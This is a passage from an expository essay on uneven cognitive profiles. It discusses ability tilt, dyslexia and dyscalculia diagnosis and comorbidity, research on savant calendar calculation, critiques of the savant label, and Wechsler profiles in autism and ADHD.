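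Tilt also contributed little. Judging by the study's test statistics, adding it to a model that already contained level raised R² by about 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points.

The equivalence holds for models that simply add up weighted scores. Shape could still matter in other ways, for instance if tilt had a bigger effect on abler people. Ganzach and colleagues tested this by adding level multiplied by tilt, and found such an effect for pay in both cohorts and for education in the older one, but R² rose by at most 0.7 percentage points. Since (M + V)(M − V) equals M² − V², this result can also be explained without tilt, if each additional step in mathematics brings a larger gain than the last. None of these models tests whether being uneven in either direction helps or hurts. That would require a term such as (M − V)², which is large whenever the two scores are far apart, whichever is higher.

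### Doing a job and choosing one

Tilt adds equally little to predictions of how well people do their jobs. Kato and Scherbaum (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance*, used test scores and supervisors' ratings for 23,994 American workers in 80 jobs. They worked out which abilities each job needed most and found that people whose tilt matched the job usually did better, but the average correlation was 0.04. Tilt raised R² by 0.007 on average over g alone, and by 0.003 over g plus the one specific ability that the job needed more. Even the 0.003 is not evidence that shape matters, because adding the difference between two abilities to a model that already contains one of them is mathematically the same as adding the other.

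The data were decades old, most of the jobs were fairly simple, and supervisors' ratings measure performance only roughly, so a stronger link may exist in more specialized work. But these results give no reason to think that the shape of a profile in itself helps or hinders people.

The SMPY findings about fields still hold after the critique. Ganzach and colleagues consider it trivial that mathematical ability predicts success in STEM better than verbal ability does. The direction of the effect is unsurprising, but it was not obvious that a few hours of testing at 13 would predict anything about a person's work at 48. The algebra only changes how this result is described, as different weights for mathematical, verbal and spatial abilities in different fields.

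Tilt remains a convenient way to describe how people choose between fields, because choosing involves comparison. Of two people who are equally good at mathematics, the better writer has more attractive alternatives to engineering. In the equation, this would appear as a negative weight on verbal ability. Lubinski and Benbow report a pattern that fits this in two groups, totaling 579 people, who by age 13 had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning. Essentially all of them had estimated IQs of around 160 or more, so few can have lacked the ability for either kind of career. Even so, those with notable accomplishments in literary and verbal fields tended to have been relatively stronger in verbal reasoning, and those with notable accomplishments in STEM relatively stronger in mathematics.

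## Do dyslexia and dyscalculia show that one ability can fail alone?

Reading or arithmetic can fail in someone whose other abilities are normal, but such cases are unusual. For decades, the standard diagnostic rule made them look typical. Dyslexia is a persistent difficulty in reading and spelling words accurately or fluently, despite teaching that works for most children. Dyscalculia is a similar difficulty in learning about numbers and arithmetic. Both are developmental conditions, meaning they emerge as a child learns rather than from damage to an existing skill.

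Estimates of how common dyslexia and dyscalculia are depend heavily on the cutoff. For dyslexia, *Toward a consensus on dyslexia* (Carroll, Holden and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of about 5% to 20%. *Global prevalence of developmental disabilities in children and adolescents* gives a worldwide figure of 7.1%, based on a meta-analysis of 58 studies. *The lost children* reports a rate of only 3.5% among 9,964 Italian children, counting only cases that specialists confirmed after two rounds of school screening. For dyscalculia, *Calculating faces* gives a range of 3–8%. In one German sample, the rate rose from 4.9% to 12.9% when researchers moved the cutoff from 1.5 to 1 SD below average. In a normal distribution, the share of scores below those cutoffs rises by a similar amount, from 6.7% to 15.9%. Reading and arithmetic skills vary continuously, with no break in the scores to mark where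 a disorder begins.

### Speech sounds and quantities

The best-supported account of dyslexia is that it comes from a weakness in phonological processing, the handling of speech sounds. Letters represent sounds, so a child who can't easily hear the three sounds in "cat" will struggle to match them to its three letters. Many children with dyslexia have this problem. They also tend to have trouble repeating made-up words and to be slow at naming rows of familiar pictures or digits. *Phonological Skills and Their Role in Learning to Read*, a review of 235 studies by Melby-Lervåg, Lyster and Hulme, found that children with dyslexia had a large deficit in phonemic awareness, the ability to pick out individual speech sounds.

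Learning to read also sharpens a child's awareness of sounds, so this weakness could be a result of reading badly. But *Dispelling Myths and Misunderstandings About Defining and Remediating Dyslexia* (Austin, Filderman and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of children with a family history of dyslexia who had phonological weaknesses before they were taught to read. Phonology doesn't account for every case, since *Distinct neural signatures of cognitive subtypes of dyslexia* describes German children who had dyslexia without a phonological deficit. German spelling is very regular, which may make the sounds of words easier for beginners to learn.

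Theories of dyscalculia differ on whether the sense of quantity is weak. Most people can tell without counting that a cloud of 30 dots has more dots than a cloud of 20, or that a plate holds three cookies. On the number-sense account, these abilities work poorly in dyscalculia, so numerals never acquire a clear meaning. On the access account, children with dyscalculia have a sound sense of quantity but are slow to connect it with symbols such as "7".

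A child with weak number sense should do badly at comparing dots as well as digits, whereas a child who has trouble linking digits to quantities should do badly only with digits. Researchers have found both patterns, so dyscalculia may well be more than one condition. In 2007 Laurence Rousselle and Marie-Pascale Noël reported that children with mathematical difficulties were worse than other children at comparing digits but not at comparing collections of objects. In 2010 Manuela Piazza and colleagues reported that ten-year-olds with dyscalculia compared dots about as precisely as typical five-year-olds.

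### The old rule about IQ

In 1968 the World Federation of Neurology defined dyslexia as the failure of children with conventional schooling to attain language skills "commensurate with their intellectual abilities." This idea became the discrepancy rule, which counted children as dyslexic only if their reading fell well below what their IQ predicted. According to NIH (2011), US special education law originally required schools to use this rule.

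With reading and IQ both on a scale with an average of 100 and an SD of 15, and a correlation of r between them, the prediction is

predicted reading = 100 + r × (IQ − 100)

Suppose r is 0.5 and the rule requires a shortfall of at least 15 points. *Do we really need a new definition of dyslexia?* gives the example of two children who both have a reading score of 85, one with an IQ of 110 and the other with an IQ of 99. The formula predicts reading scores of 105 and 99.5, so their shortfalls are 20 and 14.5 points. The child with the higher IQ qualifies for help, but the other child, who reads just as badly, does not. A child with an IQ of 130 and an exactly average reading score would also count as dyslexic under this rule.

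This would be defensible if poor readers with an IQ gap had a different problem from those without one. In 2002 Karla Stuebing and colleagues tested this in a meta-analysis of 46 studies. The groups differed by about 0.1 SDs or less in behavior and school achievement. Children with an IQ gap scored about 0.3 SDs higher in cognitive abilities, but the studies had used IQ to divide the groups. The groups hardly differed on the skills closest to reading, such as phonological awareness.

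Tanaka and colleagues (2011), in *The brain basis of the phonological deficit in dyslexia*, made the same comparison with brain scans of 131 children. The children judged whether pairs of written words, such as "bate" and "gait", rhymed. Poor readers showed reduced activity in left-brain areas important for reading, and the pattern was similar whether or not their IQs were higher than their reading scores.

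Children with dyslexia and poor readers with low IQs are similar but not identical. *Developmental Trajectories for Children With Dyslexia and Low IQ Poor Readers* reports that phonological awareness developed atypically in children with dyslexia but was only delayed in poor readers with low IQs. The reverse was true of memory for speech sounds. *Shared temporoparietal dysfunction in dyslexia and typical readers with discrepantly high IQ* (2016) reports that people who read normally, but far below what their IQ predicts, share some of the unusual brain function found in dyslexia. A gap between IQ and reading ability may therefore be biologically meaningful. But there is little evidence that IQ predicts how much a poor reader gains from good teaching, which is a serious problem for a rule that schools used to decide who got that teaching.

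A 2004 revision of the US law allowed schools to identify learning disabilities by a child's failure to respond to good instruction. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association dropped the requirement for a gap between IQ and achievement from its diagnostic manual, though the World Health Organization's classification still requires reading to be below the level expected for a person's age and intellectual ability.

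The two latest definitions of dyslexia also reject the old rule, in slightly different ways. Carroll, Holden and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which a panel rates statements anonymously, sees the group's responses and then rates the statements again. Their 58 experts included researchers, teachers and people with dyslexia, and a statement needed 80% agreement. Their definition describes dyslexia as processing difficulties that affect learning to read and spell, with literacy weak in relation to age, teaching and "level of other attainments". The panel considered an IQ gap a possible indicator, but neither necessary nor sufficient for a diagnosis.

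The International Dyslexia Association's 2002 definition of dyslexia called the difficulties "often unexpected in relation to other cognitive abilities". Its *2025 Dyslexia Definition Project* (2025) dropped this phrase because it had encouraged schools to look for IQ gaps and telling patterns in children's cognitive profiles. The new definition refers instead to difficulties that persist despite teaching that works for the child's peers. It does not require an uneven profile, so a child whose other abilities are also weak can have dyslexia.

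Some American schools still identify learning disabilities by looking for a pattern of strengths and weaknesses, such as poor reading and a related cognitive weakness alongside otherwise intact abilities. Austin and colleagues report that different versions of this method often identify different students, and that students' profiles change between testing sessions. This is unsurprising because differences between scores are much less stable than the scores themselves.

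### How selection creates isolated cases

If reading and IQ correlate at 0.5, people who are 2 standard deviations (SDs) below average in reading have an average IQ of 85, which is 1 SD below average. The SD of their IQs is 15 × √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 13 points, so only about 12% of them have an IQ of 100 or more.

Suppose a clinic diagnoses dyslexia only if a person's IQ is at least 1.5 SDs above their reading score. In this group, that requires an IQ of at least 92.5. About 28% of the group qualify, and their average IQ is 101. The other 72% read just as badly but have an average IQ of 79. A clinician who saw only the diagnosed people would conclude that dyslexia leaves general ability untouched, but the rule had excluded everyone in the group with an IQ below 92.5.

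Researchers often use a milder filter and exclude only poor readers whose IQ is below some minimum. With a minimum of 85, the remaining people in this example would have an average IQ of about 95, still below the general average. Similarly, *Parietal function in good and poor readers* included only dyslexic participants with nonverbal intelligence in the normal range, but as a group they still scored significantly lower on it than typical readers of the same age.

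Selection may also contribute to the popular belief that dyslexia brings special gifts. Poor readers who become famous entrepreneurs probably had other strengths, and those without them are less likely to become famous. The Delphi panel concluded that there is little evidence that dyslexia improves creativity or visual-spatial skill.

A study of university students shows how hard it can be to distinguish a learning disorder from ordinary variation among a person's scores and from the effects of selection. Zonca, Bizzaro and Girelli (2026), in *What Lies Behind Diagnostic Labels?*, examined the records of 166 first-year students in Milan with diagnosed learning disorders. On average, the students scored 108 for reasoning but 92 for a combination of working memory and processing speed. Among the 123 who had taken the adult Wechsler test, the gap between verbal and perceptual indexes was as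 large as 48 points. One student's working memory score was 53 points below their processing speed score. The study's title describes high variability within individuals as the "true cognitive signature" of these students.

However, the study had no control group, and healthy people also have large gaps. If two indexes correlate at 0.45, the differences between them have an SD of about 16 points in the general population, and the largest difference among 123 people would be around 44 points. A higher correlation would lower both figures somewhat. The students' differences had SDs of 16 points for one pair of indexes and 17 for the other, so their gaps were at most modestly larger than normal.

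The 16-point average difference between reasoning and the combined memory and speed score is more distinctive, since healthy people have no such difference on average. But selection probably exaggerates it. Zonca and colleagues excluded 13 students whose reasoning scores were below 85, but no one for weak working memory. Students with weak reasoning are also less likely to reach university.

### Do the two conditions occur together?

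*Prevalence of risk for dyslexia, risk for dyscalculia, and their comorbidity* (Loredo, Luque and colleagues, 2025) reports on 691 Spanish schoolchildren, aged about 11, who took short reading and mathematics tests on tablets. The researchers classed 59 children as at risk of dyslexia and 29 as at risk of dyscalculia. If the two risks were independent, the share of children with both would be the product of the separate rates, which comes to two or three children, but there were 14.

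The table compares this result with two others. *Analyzing Global Components in Developmental Dyscalculia and Dyslexia* covers 325 children, and *Co-Occurrence and Causality Among ADHD, Dyslexia, and Dyscalculia* (2025) covers more than 21,000 Dutch twins and siblings. The expected overlap is the product of the two rates.

| Study | Reading difficulty | Number difficulty | Both, if independent | Both, observed | Observed ÷ expected |
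|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loredo and colleagues | 8.5% | 4.2% | 0.36% | 2.0% | 5.7 |
| *Analyzing Global Components* | 3.7% | 7.1% | 0.26% | 2.2% | 8.2 |
| *Co-Occurrence and Causality* | 9.8% | 10.2% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 1.9 |

The conditions clearly overlap more than chance would predict. The two large ratios depend on only 14 and 7 children, so the Dutch figure is the most precise. Different tests and cutoffs also affect the results.

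Loredo and colleagues found that 14 children were at risk of both dyslexia and dyscalculia. They made up 48% of the 29 children at risk of dyscalculia, but only 24% of the 59 at risk of dyslexia. The different group sizes explain this asymmetry more simply than the paper's suggestion that it reflects the different mental demands of reading and arithmetic. Children at risk of either condition were 5.7 times as likely to be at risk of the other as children in the whole sample.

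The overlap may not need a special explanation either, because reading and mathematics scores correlate across the whole range of ability. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 at these rates would put about 1.5% of children in both groups. The Spanish study estimated a correlation of 0.66 between the underlying reading and mathematics abilities, which would put about 2.2% in both. The observed figure was 2.0%, so the positive correlation among ordinary scores (the positive manifold) could account for nearly all of the overlap.

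A child can still fall below the diagnostic cutoff for one ability but not the other. In the Dutch study, 77% of the children with dyslexia, dyscalculia or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) had only one of the three. But a child with one diagnosis may also be weak in other areas. A child in the bottom 10% for reading and at the 15th percentile for arithmetic would count as having dyslexia alone, though most of their classmates are better at both.

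### Several weaknesses at once

In 2006 the psychologist Bruce Pennington proposed the multiple-deficit model, which explains why learning disorders overlap without being identical. Many genetic and environmental factors raise or lower a child's risk by changing how several cognitive abilities develop. No single weak ability is necessary or sufficient for a disorder. Some of these abilities matter for both reading and arithmetic, so a weakness in one of them raises the risk of both dyslexia and dyscalculia. Others matter mainly for one subject.

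A toy version has one shared ability S, such as general language skill, plus a phonological ability P and a number ability N. If the three are unrelated and each has an SD of 1, the scores could be

reading = 0.71 × S + 0.71 × P

arithmetic = 0.71 × S + 0.71 × N

The correlation between reading and arithmetic is then 0.71², or about 0.5. These equations have the same form as the equation for g, with S in place of g. The table shows the average z-scores for children who are 2 SDs below average in reading.

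| Children 2 SDs low in reading | Shared ability S | Phonological ability P | Number ability N | Arithmetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | −1.4 | −1.4 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Those with average arithmetic | −0.9 | −1.9 | +0.9 | 0.0 |

In this model, children who read badly but have average arithmetic scores typically have a weakness that affects both skills. Their problem appears isolated because an above-average number ability makes up for that weakness in arithmetic. Their phonological weakness is also more severe than that of poor readers in general.

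Twin studies support the idea of shared risks. The Dutch researchers assessed children at 7 and 10, so they could examine whether an early problem in one area led to a later problem in another. Reading seemed to influence spelling, but genetic influences common to all the traits better explained the other links. *Insights into Dyslexia Genetics Research from the Last Two Decades* cites a meta-analysis of 38 twin studies that found an average genetic correlation of 0.71 between dyslexia and dyscalculia. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same genetic influences affected both, so 0.71 allows for some influences specific to each.

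The model's flexibility is a weakness because, with enough shared and separate factors, it can fit almost any pattern of overlap. It is informative only when researchers identify those factors, and they have made uneven progress. According to the Delphi study, the evidence for a causal role in dyslexia is stronger for phonological skills than for other candidates, and no evidence shows that working memory or general processing speed is a cause.

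### Damaged brains and developing brains

Some of the clearest cases of one ability failing alone come from adults with brain injuries. In 1892 the neurologist Joseph Jules Dejerine described a man who, after a stroke, could not read words, even ones he had just written, but could still speak, write and recognize numerals. In 1982 Elizabeth Warrington described a doctor who became slow and unreliable at simple sums after a brain hemorrhage, though he could still estimate answers and explain what the operations meant.

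Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when a patient loses one ability but keeps another. The evidence is most convincing when other patients have the opposite pattern, because then the lost ability can't simply be the harder of the two. These cases are good evidence that adult skills depend on partly separate processes in the brain, but a poor guide to how often abilities fail alone, since researchers are more likely to publish a striking case than the case of a patient with many problems.

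The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith objected to interpreting developmental disorders in the same way. A stroke damages a brain whose skills have already formed, whereas a child with a genetic condition has had an unusual brain from the start, and each ability develops alongside the others and partly through them. She therefore thought it a mistake to treat the child's mind as a normal one with a single broken part. The child might even get a normal test score by doing the task in an unusual way.

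A 1999 study by Karmiloff-Smith, Sarah Paterson and others supports this view. It compared people with two genetic conditions, Williams syndrome and Down syndrome. Adults with Williams syndrome were worse with numbers than adults with Down syndrome, but toddlers with Williams syndrome were better than toddlers with Down syndrome at noticing a change in the number of objects in a picture. An adult's strengths and weaknesses were thus a poor guide to which abilities had been weak early in life.

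Her objection applies less strongly to dyslexia, where a phonological weakness, meaning difficulty with speech sounds, is often present before reading begins and remains into adulthood. But the child's other abilities can still change. Children who find reading hard tend to read less, so they meet fewer new words and learn fewer facts from books. Over the years, the difficulty with speech sounds can lower their scores even on vocabulary tests that involve no reading.

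## What do savants show about isolated talent?

People with savant syndrome have a developmental condition or disability along with an outstanding ability far above their general functioning. They raise the question of whether one ability can flourish alone, rather than fail alone as in dyslexia. In 1887 the British doctor J. Langdon Down described ten such people, including a boy who had memorized a history of the Roman Empire and could recite it forward or backward. Treffert's *Savant Syndrome* (2013) lists five usual areas of skill: music, art, mathematics, mechanical or spatial ability, and calendar calculation (naming the weekday of a given date).

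Savant syndrome has no official threshold because neither of the main diagnostic manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's and the World Health Organization's, lists it as a diagnosis. Treffert distinguishes three levels. People with splinter skills, the most common kind, have memorized such things as bus timetables or license plates. Talented savants have a musical, artistic or other skill that also stands out among their peers. Prodigious savants, who are extremely rare, would count as prodigies or geniuses even if they had no disability. The standard of comparison changes across these levels, from the person's own general level to the whole population.

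### How common are savants?

Treffert estimates that about one in ten autistic people has savant skills and that about half of savants are autistic. Daniel and Menashe (2020), in *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences between savant and non-savant*, quote a range of 10–30% for exceptional abilities among autistic people, and 26% of the 2,744 autistic children in their own data qualified. Parents described their child's spatial, musical, drawing, reading and computational skills in an interview, and a child qualified if at least one skill was definitely above both the child's general level and the normal level for the population. Simply Psychology's *Identification Of Exceptional Skills In Autistic Children* reports published estimates of 10–63%. The figure can change substantially depending on which skills are included, what threshold is used and who judges.

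The claim that half of savants are autistic is hard to reconcile with Treffert's other figures. Treffert puts the rate of savants at 1 in 10 among autistic people and 1 in 1,400 among people with intellectual disabilities or brain disorders other than autism. For the two groups to contain equal numbers of savants, the second group would have to be 140 times as large as the first. About 1% of people are autistic by current estimates, so the second group would be larger than the world's population. The figures must come from different definitions or samples, and the "half" may date from a time when doctors diagnosed autism much less often.

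Treffert says that most savants have IQs between 50 and 70, but the children with exceptional skills in Daniel and Menashe's data had an average IQ of 96, compared with 76 for the other autistic children. So even among these autistic children, talent tended to go with higher general ability. The definition of exceptional skills probably explains part of the difference, because a child with a high IQ is more likely to do something better than the general population.

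### How to name the weekday of a date

Anyone can learn calendar calculation because the calendar is so regular. An ordinary year has 365 days, which is 52 weeks and one day. A date therefore falls one weekday later each year, or two weekdays later if a 29 February has come in between. Over 28 years, a date moves forward 28 weekdays, plus 7 more for the leap days. The total is 35, or exactly five weeks, so the date returns to its original weekday. For example, 6 December 1998 and 6 December 2026 are both Sundays. The 28-year pattern fails across years such as 1900 and 2100, which are divisible by four but have no leap day, though the whole calendar repeats every 400 years.

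Some months within a year also start on the same weekday. September and December always do, because 1 September and 1 December are 91 days, or exactly 13 weeks, apart. In a non-leap year, January matches October, April matches July, and February matches both March and November.

Suppose you know only that 1 September 2026 is a Tuesday, and someone asks about 24 December 1998.

1. Add 28 years. The answer is the same as for 24 December 2026.
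2. December starts on the same weekday as September, so 1 December 2026 is a Tuesday.
3. Add three weeks. 22 December is also a Tuesday.
4. Count forward two days. 24 December is a Thursday.

A savant could also name the weekday of a date from memory, without calculating it. A year can start on any of seven weekdays and either has a leap day or doesn't, so there are only 14 possible calendars. Memorizing all 14, and which one applies to each year, would be enough.

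### Memory or calculation?

Errors and response times can show which method a savant uses. In *An analysis of calendar performance in two autistic calendar savants*, Kennedy and Squire (2007) asked two people for the weekdays of well over a thousand dates each. DG, a boy of about 9, got 82% right for the years 1993–1998. RN, a man in his thirties, got 78% right for 1971–1999. Both took about five seconds per date. But RN got only 27% right for 1900–1960, when guessing would get 14%. Anyone who knew the 28-year rule could have worked out 1952 from 1980, so RN apparently didn't know it.

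DG did best on the first day of each month, but he was no slower or less accurate on the 8th than on the 2nd, which suggests that he did not count forward from the first. Kennedy and Squire concluded that both savants had memorized the 14 calendars. However, DG could use this knowledge better than RN. After seeing one month's calendar page for one second, DG correctly answered 94% of questions about other dates in that year. RN correctly answered 35% after looking for 10 to 30 seconds.

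Other savants seem to know the calendar's structure, though they often can't explain it. In *The structure of savant calendrical knowledge*, Heavey, Hermelin and colleagues (2012) gave savants lists of eight dates to remember and told them not to work out the weekdays. The savants recalled an average of 6.3 dates when they were 28 years apart, but only about 4 when they were 11 or 17 years apart. The dates in each half of every list fell on the same weekday, so the weekday alone can't explain the better recall at 28 years. A list of Easter Sundays, whose dates depend on the moon, was no easier to remember than a list of other Sundays until the researchers told the savants what the dates had in common.

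Most of the savants could not say what linked the dates in a list. Heavey and colleagues compare this to grammar, which people learn from many examples and use correctly without being able to state the rules. The study had no comparison group because most people remember too few dates for the test to work. It is therefore unclear whether non-autistic calendar calculators would show the same pattern.

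A single person can also use both routes. *Two Day-Date Processing Methods in an Autistic Savant Calendar Calculator* (De Marco and Iavarone) describes a man who got 98% of dates right over a 40-year span. He took longer over more distant future dates, as you would expect if he was calculating. Distance made no difference for past dates, which he mostly linked to events in his own life. *Calendar calculating in savants with autism and healthy calendar calculators* (Dubischar-Krivec, Neumann and colleagues, 2008) reports a similar pattern in three autistic savants and three non-autistic calculators. The savants were faster and more accurate than the other group for dates in the past 50 years, but not for dates in the next 50. The groups were so small that this is slim evidence, but it makes sense if savants rely more on dates they have already come across.

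### Why some autistic people and not others?

Studies of people who already have a skill can't easily show why they developed it when others with the same condition did not. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* (Hughes, Ward and colleagues, 2018) therefore compared 44 autistic adults with savant skills, 36 autistic adults without them, and 31 adults with neither autism nor a savant skill. The savants reported their own skills, most often memory, mathematics and art. All three groups filled in questionnaires about sensory sensitivity (such as whether bright lights hurt), obsessional behavior, cognitive style, autistic traits and systemizing, which is the drive to find rules and patterns.

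The savants scored higher than the other autistic adults on sensory sensitivity, systemizing, technical and spatial interests, and a scale that combined worries with a need to get things "just right". On the first three, the other autistic adults scored between the savants and the controls or close to the controls. The two autistic groups did not differ reliably in social skills, communication, attention to detail or preference for details over wholes, so the savants were not simply more autistic.

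These results are suggestive but fairly weak. The questionnaires had 17 scales in total, and three of the four differences had p-values between 0.02 and 0.03, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in two or three of every hundred comparisons. The evidence was stronger for the fourth difference, on the technical and spatial scale, but that scale includes statements such as "I am fascinated by numbers". More than a third of the savants had named mathematics as a savant skill, so this difference partly reflects how the researchers formed the group.

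In a second experiment, Hughes and colleagues taught calendar calculation to 58 people, none of whom had reported it as a skill. Three online tutorials covered matching months, which start on the same weekday, months that start on consecutive weekdays, and the fact that the 1st, 8th, 15th, 22nd and 29th of a month share a weekday. The training took about 35 minutes and dealt only with 2015. In the final test of 40 dates, half of the questions had the same answer as the previous question because the two months matched. People who had learned the rule about matching months should answer these questions faster, and participants did so when all the groups were taken together.

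| Group | People | Correct answers | Average time on the harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic savants | 13 | 74% | 17.8 seconds |
| Autistic adults without savant skills | 10 | 58% | 12.1 seconds |
| Adults with neither | 35 | 77% | 12.1 seconds |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but the savants were reliably slower. The groups enjoyed the task about equally and reported similar strategies. Hughes and colleagues think the savants were checking their answers, which would fit the need to get things "just right". Another possibility is that the savants found the task harder. Hughes and colleagues argue against this because the groups had done equally well on an arithmetic test, but nearly everyone got at least 19 of its 20 sums right, so the test was a poor measure of differences in ability. The clearest result is that the people with no savant skill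 did so well after half an hour.

### Perception, practice, memory or release?

Some researchers trace savant skills to the way autistic people perceive details and patterns. In the psychiatrist Laurent Mottron's version, veridical mapping, savants are unusually good at noticing that two systems have matching structures, such as musical pitches and their names, or dates and weekdays. *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* describes a savant who thinks of the week as a musical scale, with C for Monday and D for Tuesday, and who got 18 of 20 dates right. Hughes and colleagues taught savants and controls the calendar's rules for half an hour and found no support for the theory, since the savants learned the rules no more accurately than the controls. But a short lesson is not much like years of browsing calendars alone, so the theory may still be right about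 how savants begin.

The evidence for practice is better. DG knew little about the dates of 1993 during his first year of testing, but between two sessions less than three weeks apart, his accuracy for that year rose from 37% to 96%. He later lost interest in calendars and began to memorize highway maps and the weather in various cities. Practice doesn't explain why a child would want to spend so much time on calendars. Obsessional traits may be one reason. Francesca Happé and Pedro Vital suggest another, that less interest in other people frees time and attention for other things. If so, savants should have weaker social skills, but Hughes and colleagues found no difference, and the children with exceptional skills in Daniel and Menashe's data had slightly fewer social difficulties than other autistic children.

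Treffert holds that a massive but narrow memory accompanies every savant skill. *Defining the clinical and cognitive phenotype of child savants with autism spectrum* (2017) reports that child savants had much better working memory than other autistic children. However, Heavey and colleagues cite earlier research in which calendar savants were better than other people at remembering lists of years, but not lists of words. DG likewise beat children of his age at learning dates and times of day but did worse with sentences and digits. This pattern looks more like the memory that experts of all kinds develop for their own subject than like a powerful general memory that produces the skill.

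In 1999 the neuroscientist Allan Snyder, with John Mitchell, proposed that everyone has savant skills but most people can't reach them. Another neuroscientist, Vilayanur Ramachandran, recalls in Discover's *The Inner Savant* that "everyone in the world was skeptical". Snyder's *Explaining and inducing savant skills* argues that the brain normally packages raw information into concepts before it reaches awareness. Most people who draw a horse, for example, draw their idea of a horse. According to the theory, this packaging partly fails in savants, so they have "privileged access" to the details underneath.

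If that is right, suppressing the part of the brain that does the packaging should bring out savant skills in anyone. In 2003 Snyder and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the left side of 11 volunteers' heads, and the drawing style of four changed markedly. When Robyn Young and colleagues tried a similar method with 17 people in 2004, five improved on some savant-type tasks. In 2006 Snyder's group reported that 10 of 12 volunteers became better at guessing how many dots had flashed on a screen. These studies are small, and people's scores on such tasks vary between attempts even without the pulses. No volunteer acquired a skill comparable to drawing a city from memory.

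Skills that appear after brain damage offer some support for Snyder's idea. Treffert describes a nine-year-old who developed unusual mechanical skills after a bullet wound to the left side of the brain, and a boy who became a calendar calculator after surgeons removed his left hemisphere. The neurologist Bruce Miller reported on 12 people with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that damages the front and sides of the brain, who developed artistic or musical skills as other abilities declined. Their scans showed poor function in the left temporal lobe, roughly where the theory predicts. But these are striking cases that doctors chose to publish, and probably few of the patients had taken drawing or music tests beforehand. People may also paint more because illness has left them with fewer inhibitions and more time.

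Nadia, an autistic girl who drew strikingly realistic horses as a small child, also seems to fit. She gradually lost this ability while intensive teaching improved her speech, as if language had blocked her access to raw detail. But Treffert considers her an exception and says the many savants he has known kept their skills as they grew and learned. The British artist Stephen Wiltshire, who is famous for drawing cityscapes from memory, also kept his.

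Treffert combines the release theory with a much less plausible claim, that savants "know things they never learned" because they inherited the knowledge. His main example is calendar calculation, but the modern calendar dates from 1582, far too recently for people to have evolved innate knowledge of its rules. Heavey and colleagues offer a simpler account, that savants learn the rules from seeing many dates paired with weekdays, without being taught or realizing they have learned anything.

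### Are savants better than experts?

In calendar calculation, at least, people without savant syndrome can match or beat savants. Budge's *It will happen on the 32nd of the month* describes Richard Cowan and Neil O'Connor's comparison of six savants with a Princeton mathematics professor who had invented his own method as a teenager. The professor was faster than all but one of the savants on dates in the 20th century, and faster than all of them on dates from 2079 to 2099. He struggled only with reverse questions, such as which years have 1 March on a Wednesday, while the abler savants quickly listed the years. This is what you would expect if he had a procedure for turning dates into weekdays and they had a body of knowledge they could search in either direction.

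*Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* (Minati and Sigala, 2013) describes a sociable, non-autistic man with a postgraduate education in mathematics who could name the weekday for up to 93 dates in a minute, or one every 0.65 seconds. His method takes an average of four additions and three divisions per date. The eight savants whom Heavey and colleagues tested averaged between 1.7 and 6.4 seconds per date, though the tests were not identical.

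Calendar calculation therefore seems superhuman mainly because so few people learn it. A calendar savant would have a very high z-score relative to ordinary adults, but so would almost anyone who had practiced for a few years. Many savants would be about average among practiced calculators.

Music is a more demanding test because millions of people practice it. In 1989 Beate Hermelin and colleagues compared improvisations by Leslie Lemke, a blind savant pianist, with those of a professional musician. They judged both musicians to be highly inventive and attributed the differences to taste and personality. So at least one savant has performed music at a professional level. Such prodigious savants are rare, and most savants' skills exceed only their own general ability or the ability of people who have never tried the skill.

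Savants are evidence that someone can become excellent at a particular skill without high general ability. Of the eight calendar savants in Heavey and colleagues' study, the fastest scored 76 on a reasoning test where the average is 100, and the slowest scored 108. Savants are weaker evidence for multiple intelligences, meaning separate abilities with no general one behind them, though Treffert considers them strong evidence. The general factor describes how test scores correlate across a population, and a few exceptional people hardly affect those correlations. A skill that depends on thousands of hours with calendars is also very different from the broad abilities that intelligence tests try to measure.

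### Straus's objection

The music theorist Joseph Straus, who writes about disability, rejects the category of "savant". In a 2014 essay he goes through its successive names, from "idiot savant" onward, and proposes replacing them with "Autistic People Who Are Good at Things". People credit a non-disabled child's brilliant piano playing to talent and work, but when the child is autistic they look for a syndrome and treat the playing as a symptom to explain. Straus thinks this turns disabled people into curiosities whose achievements amaze others only because of what else they can't do.

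Much of the research supports Straus. The definition of savant syndrome depends on a contrast between a person's skill and their limitations, so two people with the same skill can receive different labels. The studies of calendar calculation mostly point to interest, practice and well-organized knowledge, which also explain skill in people without a disability. Treffert describes savant abilities as "islands of genius" in "jarring juxtaposition" to a person's limitations, which is the kind of description Straus has in mind.

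Without the label, researchers would still need a name for what they are counting. They would also still have to explain why exceptional skills are more common among autistic people than among people with other disabilities, if they really are. But they could study why autistic people often become good at music or calendar dates without assuming that the skill is part of a disorder.

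## Are autistic people's profiles more uneven than other people's?

Autistic people's test profiles are probably more uneven than other people's on average, but the two groups overlap a great deal, and the direct evidence comes from a few fairly small studies. Autism is a developmental condition involving difficulties with social communication, along with repetitive behavior or unusually focused interests. Some autistic people have savant skills, but you can infer little about the rest of a person's profile from one outstanding skill.

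### The average profile

Most of the research concerns average scores on the Wechsler tests. *Cognitive Profile of Autism and Intellectual Disorder in Wechsler's Scales* (Ferreira, Silva and colleagues, 2026) combined 31 studies. Autistic people without an intellectual disability averaged 100 for perceptual reasoning (solving visual problems) and 99 for verbal comprehension, but 92 for working memory and 88 for processing speed. The general population averages 100 on each.

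Wilson (2024), in *Cognitive Profile in Autism and ADHD*, found much the same pattern in a meta-analysis of 1,842 people who had taken recent versions of the tests. Average verbal and nonverbal reasoning scores did not differ reliably from 100 in any group. The table shows how many points below 100 each group averaged on the other two indexes.

| Group | Working memory | Processing speed |
|---|---|---|
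| Autistic children | 10.9 | 13.4 |
| Autistic adults | No reliable difference | 13.3 |
| Children with ADHD | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Adults with ADHD | 4.8 | No reliable difference |

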